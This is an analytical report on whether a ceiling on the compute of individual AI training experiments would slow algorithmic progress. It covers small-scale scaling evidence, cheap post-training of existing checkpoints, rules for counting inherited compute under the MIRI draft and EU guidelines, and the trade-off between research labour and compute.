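Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, are more optimistic about research with little compute. They trained scaled-down versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, added one method at a time, and measured the compute-equivalent gain. On the smaller model, they found a combined gain of 3.5 from three methods that they class as independent of compute: layer normalization (which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range), rotary position encoding, and a faster way of calculating attention. They infer that progress would continue even if the world's compute stopped growing.

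On the larger model, though, the same three methods gained only 1.8. The gain halved when the model doubled in size, so the results are weak evidence that the benefit doesn't depend on scale. The runs also stopped after 50,000 steps, while a full-size run takes about 600,000, so the comparison may partly reflect how fast each version learns early in training.

Two other methods made the smaller model worse. Multi-query attention had a compute-equivalent gain of 0.67 on that model, meaning that the baseline needed a third less compute to reach the same loss, and 0.93 on the larger model. Sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, went from 0.52 to 0.96. The penalty had nearly disappeared at the larger size, but neither method beat the baseline.

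Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, uses multi-query attention as an example of an idea whose value was hard to see in small models. In ordinary attention, each head keeps its own record of every earlier token. In multi-query attention, all the heads share one record, which saves memory when the model generates text. Memory was seldom a problem in 2019, when Noam Shazeer introduced the method, but it became one as models grew.

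Small models did show the benefit of multi-query attention. Sanderson and colleagues report that in Shazeer's original translation tests, the time to generate each token fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8. Researchers would have seen this twelvefold speedup if they timed the finished model, but would have rejected the method if they looked only at training loss. A ceiling on experiments wouldn't have prevented anyone from timing the model, but in 2019 people had no reason to care about its speed.

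Methods can also look better in small tests than they turn out to be. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared eleven optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Theirs is the study in which Muon's gain over AdamW shrank as the models grew, a decline that Qiu and colleagues blame on badly scaled settings. Wen's team found two other problems that bear on any small test:

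- Many earlier papers had compared their new optimizer with a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing AdamW's learning rate alone made it twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, which is as large as many of the gains those papers claimed.
- The loss curves of two optimizers can cross near the end of training, as the learning rate falls. A researcher who stops both runs early to save compute may therefore pick the wrong one.

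All of this came from runs well below 10^22 FLOP. The largest used roughly 1.4×10^21.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public model recipes and data sets from 2019 to 2025 in runs of at most 10^19 FLOP. Better data gave a gain of 12 and better recipes a gain of 3.7, but they caution that both figures might differ at larger scale. Many changes to model design matter because they keep very large runs from breaking down, which small runs seldom do. Careful data filtering helps small models, which have little capacity to spare, but large models can absorb poorer text and benefit from the extra quantity. Forethought mentions a paper which found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. Researchers confined to 10^19 FLOP would probably put too much effort into filtering and too little into stability.

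### How Google's researchers describe it

Interviews are some of the best evidence about the failed ideas that companies don't publish. In *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer*, Patel's podcast interview from early 2025, Dean, one of Google's most senior AI researchers, described how ideas get into its Gemini models. Researchers might vet 100,000 ideas at a thousandth of full scale, try the promising ones at medium and then larger scale, and put the survivors into the final recipe.

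Shazeer put the chance that an idea works at about 2%, even if a brilliant researcher feels certain of it. He told Patel that improvements fail to work well together half the time. Dean said that the way a model handles video data might, for example, interact unexpectedly with the way it updates its parameters. The largest runs are "N = 1 experiments", in which a group of people study a single run and try to understand why it is or isn't working.

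A compute ceiling would block the later stages of this funnel. How much of the first stage it would allow depends on the size of the final model. A thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP run is 10^23 FLOP, which a ceiling of 10^22 would forbid. If training runs were capped at 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth would be 10^21, which the same ceiling would allow.

These are two people's recollections from one company, and we can't learn from them how many ideas that looked bad at a thousandth of full scale would have worked at full scale. Google wouldn't know either, since it doesn't scale up the ideas that fail. Laboratories already lose such ideas without a ceiling, which would only lower the scale at which they make the first cut. Shazeer also thought that researchers' wish to run everything at maximum scale was "a human problem", which suggests that much of the compute for those runs is unnecessary.

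### A crossover between two recipes

Suppose a laboratory compares two training recipes, A and B, in a single test. Let x be the compute of a run divided by the compute of that test, and let the losses be:

- Recipe A: 1.00 × x^(−0.050)
- Recipe B: 1.02 × x^(−0.055)

At the test scale x is 1, so B's loss is 2% higher and the laboratory would normally discard it. But B improves slightly faster with compute. The two losses are equal when x^0.005 = 1.02, which gives x = 1.02^200, or about 52.

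| Compute relative to the test | Loss of A | Loss of B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.413 | 1.491 | 5.6% higher |
| 0.01 | 1.259 | 1.314 | 4.4% higher |
| 0.1 | 1.122 | 1.158 | 3.2% higher |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.020 | 2.0% higher |
| 52 | 0.821 | 0.821 | equal |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.698 | 1.5% lower |
| 100,000 | 0.562 | 0.542 | 3.7% lower |

If the test used 10^21 FLOP, B would overtake A at about 5×10^22 FLOP, and at 10^26 FLOP it would match A's loss with half the compute. A ceiling of 10^22 FLOP would forbid every run in which B is better.

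But the laboratory can predict the crossover using only legal runs. If it also trains both recipes at a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the test scale, it finds that B's disadvantage shrinks by about 1.2 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. Extending that trend gives the correct crossover point.

Gundlach and colleagues' own study shows that this can work. They found the difference in slope between LSTMs and transformers with runs about 50,000 times smaller than the MIRI draft's free limit. By the usual formula, no transformer in their size comparison took more than about 2×10^17 FLOP, and the final experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia V100 chips, which together are about as fast as one H100. The transformer's inventors didn't need to measure a slope. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the inventors' base model took 3.3×10^18 FLOP and matched or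 beat earlier translation models, the best of which had taken 7.7×10^19.

### How noise limits the method

Random variation between runs with identical settings adds noise to every measured loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.008 for a 300-million-parameter model trained on a small data set, which is about 0.3% if the loss is around 3. *Straight to Zero* (2025) found very little variation in a 111-million-parameter model, except at the highest learning rates, where training sometimes became unstable.

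If each run has noise of 0.3%, comparing A and B at two sizes a factor of ten apart gives the change in their gap with a standard error of about 0.6 points. The true change is 1.2 points, so the result is suggestive but could be chance. Using four sizes spanning three orders of magnitude reduces the error to 0.2 points per tenfold increase in size, which makes the trend clear. The team can reduce the noise further by repeating each run, which a ceiling on single runs allows.

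Chance is therefore a minor obstacle, and poor tuning is a larger one. At a slope of 0.05, an AdamW baseline that is half as fast as it should be has a loss about 3.5% too high, which is more than the 2% gap between A and B. If a team tunes A worse at one size than at the others, it can create a false crossover or hide a real one. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that scaling laws hold even for very small models, but only when researchers fully tune every run.

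Earlier disagreements over slopes support this. Kaplan's rule was fitted to fairly small models and turned out to be wrong. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace much of the error to leaving out the embedding parameters, which store the vocabulary. In a model 32 numbers wide with GPT-2's vocabulary, there are 1.6 million of these, and they can be most of the model. In the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 they are about 3%. The omission therefore distorted the small models most and tilted the fitted line. Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result by copying the same choices. They attributed the error to the treatment of the last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and settings that Kaplan's team had not tuned separately for each model size.

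Small training runs misled the field for two years about how to split compute between model size and training data, until other small runs corrected the error. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examined the newer Chinchilla rule and confirmed it.

Even well-tuned runs leave uncertainty about where two curves cross. In the example, a team that measures a slope difference of 0.004 instead of 0.005 will expect B to overtake A at 140 times the test scale, and one that measures 0.006 will expect it at 27 times. *ArchSpace* (2026), a public project for testing network designs on a shared ladder of small runs, predicted losses at up to ten times its largest tuned budget with an average error of 0.32%. That would be accurate enough to follow B's progress over that range, but the crossover is at a scale five times larger still.

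Methods that change the training data are harder to judge. Researchers cannot compare losses across different data sets, so they have to use test scores, which are noisy. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the scores of 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens varied greatly with the random seed alone. Each run took about 8×10^20 FLOP.

### What each ceiling would stop

Lowering the compute ceiling hides recipe B mainly by making it look unpromising, well before the difference in slope becomes impossible to measure. Suppose B overtakes A at 5×10^22 FLOP. With a ceiling of 10^21, the team sees that B is 2% worse but catching up. With a ceiling of 10^19, B is 4.4% worse in the largest legal run. Runs at 10^17, 10^18 and 10^19 would still reveal the difference in slope, but the same measurement errors would put the crossover anywhere between about 10^22 and 5×10^23, and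 a team might reasonably spend its time on something else.

| Kind of idea | Ceiling of 10^22 FLOP | Ceiling of 10^19 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Helps at every size, such as layer normalization | little effect | little effect |
| Helps more with scale but is already better in small runs, such as the transformer | little effect | little effect |
| Begins to help at around 10^20, such as the Chinchilla rebalancing | delays the final check | probably hides it |
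| Worse until about 5×10^22, like recipe B | delays confirmation | probably hides it |
| No sign of a benefit below about 10^23 | blocks discovery | blocks discovery |

A ceiling of 10^22 would prevent discoveries in the last row, because small runs show no trend to extrapolate. That row includes fixes for problems that arise only in very large runs, and possibly some kinds of reinforcement learning. Training by reward works only if the model already succeeds some of the time, and Forethought points to research in which small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. It considers this kind of training likely to depend on scale but finds no conclusive evidence. Nobody knows how many such ideas exist, because finding them requires large runs.

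Many of these hidden ideas wouldn't matter until a halt ended. If training is capped at 10^24 FLOP, a method that begins to help at 10^25 is useless to anyone who obeys the cap and to any covert project too small to exceed it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which better algorithms raise capabilities only as far as the available training compute can exploit them. Forethought concludes that if most progress depends on scale, a hard cap on training works better than previous estimates implied and there is less need to ban research. During such a halt, a 10^22 FLOP ceiling on experiments would be useful only for hiding ideas that begin to help between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

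If the ceiling were the only restriction, companies would keep training larger models, and Forethought expects this to make scale-dependent methods easier to find. Its example is the transformer. If nobody had invented it before now, even a badly built one might need a hundred times less compute than an LSTM, so people would notice it quickly. This argument assumes that somebody tries the method at scale. Companies could still do so in a product run, but few would risk an expensive product on a method that had done worse in every small test.

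## What could be done under the ceiling with an existing frontier model?

Researchers can start an experiment from an existing checkpoint instead of training a model from scratch. A team can download a model that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, train it further with a ten-thousandth of that amount, and learn something about a model of that size. If the ceiling counts only the compute the team adds, this experiment counts the same as one that uses that much compute on a toy model.

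Checkpoints would matter even more during a halt. The largest runs of late 2025 used about 500 times as much compute as the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP. Models trained before the halt would therefore be much more capable than any model a laboratory could legally train from scratch, at least until better methods made up the difference.

### How much further training the ceiling buys

Training DeepSeek-V3 further takes about 2.2×10^11 FLOP per token, at six operations for each of its 37 billion active parameters. At the same rate, its original training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

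| New compute (FLOP) | Further training on DeepSeek-V3 | Share of its original training |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 450 million tokens | 0.003% |
| 10^21 | 4.5 billion tokens | 0.03% |
| 10^22 | 45 billion tokens | 0.3% |
| 10^23 | 450 billion tokens | 3% |

Forty-five billion tokens is roughly the text of 300,000 novels. That is very little for pre-training but plenty for post-training, where a few thousand good examples can noticeably change a model. The same ceiling allows fewer tokens for larger models, such as 4.5 billion for one with ten times as many active parameters.

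Reinforcement learning uses more compute per token because the model has to write answers before it can learn from them. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, and training on it takes another 6. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its first reasoning model, gives the settings for a 32-billion-parameter version. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 answers to each of up to 32,768 tokens. With those settings, one step on DeepSeek-V3 would take at most 5×10^18 FLOP, so a ceiling of 10^22 would allow at least 2,000 steps.

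A checkpoint also lets researchers run part of the full-scale test that a ceiling would otherwise prevent. A team with a new optimizer could use it to continue training DeepSeek-V3 for a few billion tokens and watch for exploding attention scores, without repeating the first 14.8 trillion. The evidence would be imperfect, since a method can behave differently on a model that another optimizer has already trained. A checkpoint also wouldn't help test a new network design, because saved parameters fit only the design they came from. A ceiling that doesn't count the compute already used to train a checkpoint therefore restricts research on post-training much less than research on architecture.

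### What small budgets have achieved

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 difficult questions, about half of them from a single mathematics collection, and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning on each. They chose 1,000 of these for quality, difficulty and variety, and trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate the reasoning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. At the chips' full speed, that is 2.5×10^19 FLOP, or 1/400 of a 10^22 FLOP ceiling.

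They also made the trained model reason for longer by having software add the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, with OpenAI's o1-preview, a leading reasoning model of late 2024, for comparison.

| Test | Before training | After training | With longer thinking as well | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 26.7 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 44.6 |
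| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 84.0 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 85.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 49.0 | 56.6 | 59.6 | 73.3 |

The model overtook o1-preview in mathematics but stayed well behind it in science. Its AIME score rose from 8 correct answers out of 30 to 15 and then 17, though the gain from 15 to 17 could easily be luck. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial further gain. By the team's grading, only 53.6% of the 1,000 examples had correct answers, which suggests that the model mostly learned to reason at length and picked up little new mathematics.

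DeepSeek did something similar with 800,000 examples, and its 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME. If every example had been the maximum length and DeepSeek had gone through the set three times, training would have taken 1.5×10^22 FLOP. Most examples are surely much shorter than the maximum, so the run would probably have been allowed under a 10^22 FLOP ceiling.

The reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's own frontier model took much more compute. DeepSeek first used 101,000 GPU-hours on H800 chips to turn the base version of DeepSeek-V3 into a model called R1-Zero. Preparing data took another 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000. The total, 147,000 GPU-hours, would cost $294,000 at $2 an hour. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on grading AI research reports, quotes DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million GPU-hours for training V3, so everything DeepSeek counts toward R1 added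 about 5%.

V3's training averaged about 1.2×10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour. At that rate, R1-Zero took about 1.2×10^23 FLOP and R1 about 5×10^22. These are probably overestimates, because chips usually perform fewer operations per hour when generating text, but a ceiling of 10^22 FLOP would almost certainly have stopped both runs. R1-Zero improved most on hard problems. Its accuracy on the hardest of MATH's five levels rose from about 55% to 90% during training, while its accuracy on the easier levels soon settled between 90% and 95%. The 147,000 GPU-hours do not include an earlier pilot of the approach on a 30-billion-parameter model, whose results DeepSeek says gave it the confidence to scale up.

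*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gains for far less money. The researchers had a model attempt 150 mathematics problems 20 times each and kept 50 that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. They then trained the model to favour the choices that led to right answers and avoid those that led to wrong ones, but only at points in the text where it had been unsure what to write next. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained an adapter, a small add-on less than 1% of the model's size.

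The whole procedure took under ten GPU-hours per model and cost between $4 and $25. Ten hours on an H100 at full speed would be 3.6×10^19 FLOP. The procedure raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on six mathematics tests from 35.1% to 47.2%. A public version of the same model, trained with full reinforcement learning at an estimated cost of $6,300, averaged 48.5%. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the cheap method averaged 44.0%, compared with 43.6% for a version whose training cost an estimated $103,000. But the expensive version was much better at grade-school word problems, answering 94.5% correctly compared with 86.5% for the cheap method.

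Cheap post-training also works for tasks outside mathematics. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes an agent that searches for information and writes research reports. Training it cost about $1,700, compared with more than $30,000 for an earlier system of similar quality. The reinforcement learning took 750 GPU-hours on A100s, or at most 8×10^20 FLOP. Better scoring of the agent's reports cut the number of training steps from 1,900 to 140. Training longer on the same 9,000 examples brought no benefit and could make the agent worse.

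Other researchers have trained models on a single problem. *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (February 2026) reports that reinforcement learning on one example raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 29.5% to 46.8%, although progress stalled early and the method trailed ordinary reinforcement learning on most tests. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found gains outside mathematics too, especially when the problem combined several subjects. *ReSI-Math* (November 2026) cites evidence that one question can recover much of the benefit of distillation on a full data set. Training on one example can still take a lot of compute, because it may repeat the same problem thousands of times.

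### How much of the gain was already in the base model

Most of the evidence suggests that budgets as small as 10^19 FLOP mainly make a model's existing abilities more reliable rather than create new ones, which makes these results less alarming for a ceiling. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning but solved after it. When the original model tried each problem 64 times, it solved all 29 at least once, with a success rate of 23.5% on a single try.

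Akgül and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, one token at a time. The two versions ranked different tokens first at only 1% to 4% of positions. At those positions, the trained model's choice ranked about second on average in the original model and was almost never outside its top five. Making the original model write the trained model's choice at each of these positions reproduced the trained model's score exactly. This is expected, because the replacements produce the trained model's text, so the useful finding is how few tokens had to be replaced.

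Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning also adds new abilities. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked internal features, which are patterns of activity that researchers associate with particular kinds of reasoning. It found 13 features that had no measurable role in reasoning early in training but had a clear role by the end. The study of the 29 problems also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning, though learning to format answers properly had a much larger effect. Longer training takes more compute, so a ceiling would probably restrict the part of post-training that adds new abilities more than the part that brings out existing ones.

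Reliability is still valuable, particularly for long tasks. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 23.5% of the time, it will finish the whole task about once in two million attempts. If post-training raises the rate to 90% per step, it will finish about one time in three. That makes the agent a very different product, even if it could already do every step some of the time.

The base model also limits the gains. Akgül and colleagues applied the same $4 to $25 method to Mistral-7B, an older open model, and its average rose only from 5.6% to 8.9%. It solved none of the problems on one olympiad-level test before or after training. The method needs problems that the model sometimes solves, so it can do little when the model always fails. During a halt, cheap post-training would therefore bring existing checkpoints closer to their potential, and the gains should shrink as they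 approach it. Under a ceiling alone, companies would keep training better base models and could apply the same cheap methods to each one.

Nearly all of these studies used open models much weaker than the best systems of late 2026. Those systems have already had extensive post-training, so another 10^19 FLOP would probably improve them by less. The companies that own them publish too little for outsiders to check this.

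### Research that only runs the model

Much research on a checkpoint changes no parameters. Researchers write better prompts, give a model tools, combine several copies into a team, or let it reason for longer. The s1 team extended its model's reasoning by adding "Wait", which raised its AIME score by 6.7 points without any training. But the gains levelled off after about six extensions, and forcing the model to continue more often could trap it in repetitive loops.

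Longer reasoning also helps some tasks much more than others. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, with different amounts of thinking. More thinking did not reliably help on questions that depend mainly on knowing facts.

The compute limits in the MIRI draft don't cover research that only runs an existing model, because it updates no parameters. The draft also lists methods used to create frontier models, from optimizers to data generation, but explicitly excludes techniques such as prompting. A ceiling could count the compute used to run models, but at 2 operations per active parameter for each token, 10^22 FLOP would let DeepSeek-V3 write about 135 billion tokens. A popular chatbot probably writes that much routinely, so inspectors would have to tell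 research apart from ordinary use.

*The Closing Window* warns that a model needing 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few, and that a model able to do AI research could produce rapid algorithmic progress just by running. The paper accepts unrestricted use of existing models because it assumes they are not that dangerous. If that is wrong, governments would have to monitor what models are used for, and a ceiling on training experiments would do little to help.

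### Three ways to count inherited compute

The simplest rule counts only new compute, so a team needs to know only what it used itself. Under this rule, the s1 training and all of Akgül and colleagues' runs would fall far below a 10^22 ceiling. The rule is also the best one for safety research, because researchers could fine-tune a large open model to see whether a dangerous behavior survives training, and would rarely need permission. But people could just as freely train away an open model's safeguards.

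"New compute" still needs a definition. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the compute for reinforcement learning into generating answers, updating the model, and running any separate model that scores the answers. If a team generated ten answers for every one it trained on, generation would take 20 operations per parameter for each token used in training, and the update would take 6. A rule that counted only updates would therefore miss more than three-quarters of the compute. The s1 figure of 2.5×10^19 also leaves out compute, including Gemini's work on 59,029 questions, the two Qwen models that attempted every question to measure its difficulty, and the Claude model that graded their answers.

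A second rule would count all the compute used to produce a checkpoint toward any experiment that starts from it. Training a frontier model takes more compute than any ceiling under discussion allows, so this rule would prevent further training of such models, but it would also stop nearly all further training of small ones. The European Commission lists eight models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters that took between 7.5×10^22 and 6.5×10^23 FLOP to train. Under a ceiling of 10^22 FLOP, a student who fine-tuned any of them on a single graphics card would break the law.

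Such a rule would badly hurt safety research. Even the study of the 29 grade-school problems needed reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the Commission's models of about that size took 1.6×10^23 FLOP or more to train. Researchers could still run and inspect the large models already released, but could not test how training changes them. Scher and colleagues would let the coalition's technical body exempt safety evaluations, but officials would then again have to judge an experiment's purpose.

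The inheritance rule would also miss distillation, because a student trained from scratch on a frontier model's text contains none of that model's parameters. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. If the rule counted the teacher's compute, it would have to cover the large amounts of AI-written text already on the internet. The Commission excludes publicly available synthetic data from its own compute totals because providers may be unable to tell it from other public text.

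A third rule sets a separate limit for work on existing models. The EU's version is relative, with a threshold for the compute used in a modification set at one-third of the original model's training compute. The Commission explains that a given change takes more compute on a larger model, so a relative threshold treats large and small models equally. When the original training compute is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others.

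A relative limit would work backwards as a ceiling on research, because the most capable models would get the largest allowances. It would allow 1.1×10^24 FLOP on DeepSeek-V3, or about 4.9 trillion tokens, and more than 10^26 FLOP on the largest models of late 2025. The European Commission did not intend its rule to restrain research, and it acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. Its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are not legally binding, although the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties with fines since August 2026.

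The MIRI draft sets an absolute limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, although its whitelist makes 10^22 the effective limit for new techniques. The table compares the rules, treating the one-third rule as if it were a ban.

| Experiment | New compute (FLOP) | New compute only, ceiling of 10^22 | All compute inherited, ceiling of 10^22 | MIRI draft | One-third rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts for DeepSeek-V3 | none for training | legal | legal | legal | legal |
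| s1 | 2.5×10^19 | legal | illegal | legal | legal |
| Training R1 | about 5×10^22 | illegal | illegal | needs approval | legal |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | about 1.2×10^23 | illegal | illegal | borderline | legal |

A lower absolute limit would restrict some methods much more than others. With DeepSeek's settings, 10^20 FLOP would be enough for only about 20 steps of reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-V3, but about 500 steps on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Researchers would have to study reinforcement learning mostly on small models, which seems a reasonable aim for a rule about frontier capability. But 10^20 FLOP would also be enough to run the s1 training four times. A limit that prevented the s1 training would have to be below 2.5×10^19 FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in less than half an hour.

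Drafters could apply the lower limit only to checkpoints that took more than, say, 10^24 FLOP to train, and leave smaller models under the ordinary ceiling. They would also need a starting date, so that compute used before it counts as zero and all later compute is added to the model's total. Records would be hard to keep for open models, because thousands of people can hold copies and train them in different ways. Governments also can't recall the originals. *The Closing Window* points out that the parameters of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, and that no state could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

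Regulators could also judge a modification by its results. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, a study from the same EU collection as Erben and colleagues' work, proposes comparing a model's abilities or its individual answers before and after the change, with compute and data as possible proxies. This test might well count s1 as a new model, since its AIME score nearly doubled after 26 minutes of training. But researchers can't run the test until the experiment is over, so regulators could use it to decide who may release a modified model but not which experiments are legal to begin.

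## Does a limit on each experiment matter if their number is unlimited?

A ceiling on individual experiments does not limit how many a company runs. If a company must give up one experiment of 10^24 FLOP, it can use the same chips for a hundred experiments of 10^22. Its total research compute stays the same, unless the law counts a set of related experiments as one. The ceiling slows the company only to the extent that its researchers learn less from a hundred small experiments than they would have from the large one.

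Large companies have enough compute to run a great many experiments below a ceiling of 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that roughly half of its compute that year went to research and training. If that half of the chips runs at only a tenth of full speed, because research leaves chips idle between jobs, it still performs about 7×10^24 FLOP a day. That is enough for more than 700 experiments at the ceiling daily, or about 270,000 a year. With that much hardware, Google's researchers could test each of the 100,000 ideas in Jeff Dean's example at the ceiling in under five months. If the ceiling were 10^20 FLOP, the same chips could run 74,000 experiments a day, probably more than the company's staff could design.

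### How companies divide their compute

Training the models that a company releases takes only a small part of its research compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that about $500 million of it, a tenth, went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The $5 billion figure comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection.

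Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether OpenAI was unusual. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
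| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40% of the company's training cost comes from one video model whose compute Denain and Wu had to guess. They also note that they measured spending rather than FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

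More recent figures suggest that companies are using a larger share of their compute for customers. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for customers. OpenAI's research share fell from about three-quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025, but its research compute still roughly tripled because its total capacity more than quadrupled.

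A ceiling without a halt would exempt final training runs and apply to the other 80 to 90% of research compute. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of that went into experiments above 10^22 FLOP. The ceiling would hardly affect the companies if the share was a tenth, but they would have to reorganise most of their research if it was nine-tenths.

### Is research short of compute or of labour?

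Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, and chips run the tests. Suppose research effort is proportional to labour^a × compute^b, where a and b are constants. Based on interviews and surveys, the AI Futures Project assumes that ten times more experiment compute produces 2.5 times more research effort, so b is about 0.4. A tenfold cut in compute would then make research 2.5 times slower, and a hundredfold cut would make it about 6 times slower (2.5 × 2.5).

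Other people use somewhat higher values. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which b is 0.45. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economics paper on pacing rules, assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, so b is 0.5. These are all judgments rather than measurements.

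| Value of b | Tenfold cut in total compute | Hundredfold cut in total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.5 times slower | 6 times slower |
| 0.45 | 2.8 times slower | 8 times slower |
| 0.50 | 3.2 times slower | 10 times slower |

An experiment ceiling doesn't reduce total compute, because researchers can still use the compute for smaller experiments. The formula does give an upper limit on the slowdown if all FLOP are equally useful. Suppose a third of a company's research compute went into experiments above the ceiling, and the company couldn't find any other use for it. With b at 0.4, its research would slow by 15%. If the share were half, it would slow by 24%. The company would find some use for the chips, so the slowdown would be smaller.

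The assumption that all FLOP are equally useful is the weak point, as some ideas show their benefit only at scale. The formula also assumes that labour and compute can replace each other to a moderate degree. Economists use a more general version:

effort = (½ × labour^r + ½ × compute^r)^(1/r)

When r is positive, a company can make up for scarce compute with more labour fairly easily. When r is close to 0, the formula reduces to the earlier one with a and b both at 0.5. When r is well below 0, the scarcer input limits output.

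| Value of r | 100 times less compute | 10 times more labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 times slower | 4.3 times faster |
| close to 0 | 10 times slower | 3.2 times faster |
| −1 | 50 times slower | 1.8 times faster |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to measure how well labour and compute replace each other in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The result depended on how they measured compute. When they used total research compute, the two replaced each other easily. When they divided research compute by the size of a frontier training run, to get the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, labour and compute hardly replaced each other at all.

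The choice between these measures matters more for an experiment ceiling than the value of r does. If total compute is the right measure, a thousand small runs are as good as one large one, and the ceiling does little. If the right measure is the number of near-frontier experiments, a ceiling of 10^22 FLOP would reduce it to zero, and extra researchers could not make up for the loss.

Four companies over ten years is too little data to decide between the two measures. Tom Davidson pointed out in 2025 that progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford near-frontier experiments. This counts against the near-frontier measure, as do the small tests behind Muon and Kimi K2, although people know about those tests because they worked.

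### Agents that run small experiments

Until recently, a company could use only as many small runs as its staff could design and code. AI agents are loosening that limit. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program in which an AI agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one chip, and checks its loss on text that wasn't in its training data. The agent keeps the change if the loss has fallen and discards it otherwise, then tries another. It tests about twelve changes an hour. A five-minute run on an H100 takes at most 3×10^17 FLOP, less than a thirty-thousandth of a 10^22 FLOP ceiling.

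Karpathy left a loop of this kind running for about two days on a model with 12 layers. It tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that lowered the loss. He reported that these changes also helped a model with 24 layers, and that together they cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80, an improvement of 11%. But even the larger model took less than 10^20 FLOP to train, so the result doesn't show how many of the 20 would help a frontier model.

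Small runs can add up to large gains when many people contribute, as in the speed contest where Keller Jordan's group introduced Muon. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times faster, or about 4.4% per step. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that each 1% gain took people roughly 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, that is about $2,500 per 1% gain. METR then let six AI models work on the contest, starting from the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 each. Agents have made only small contributions so far, perhaps because people had already found the easy gains.

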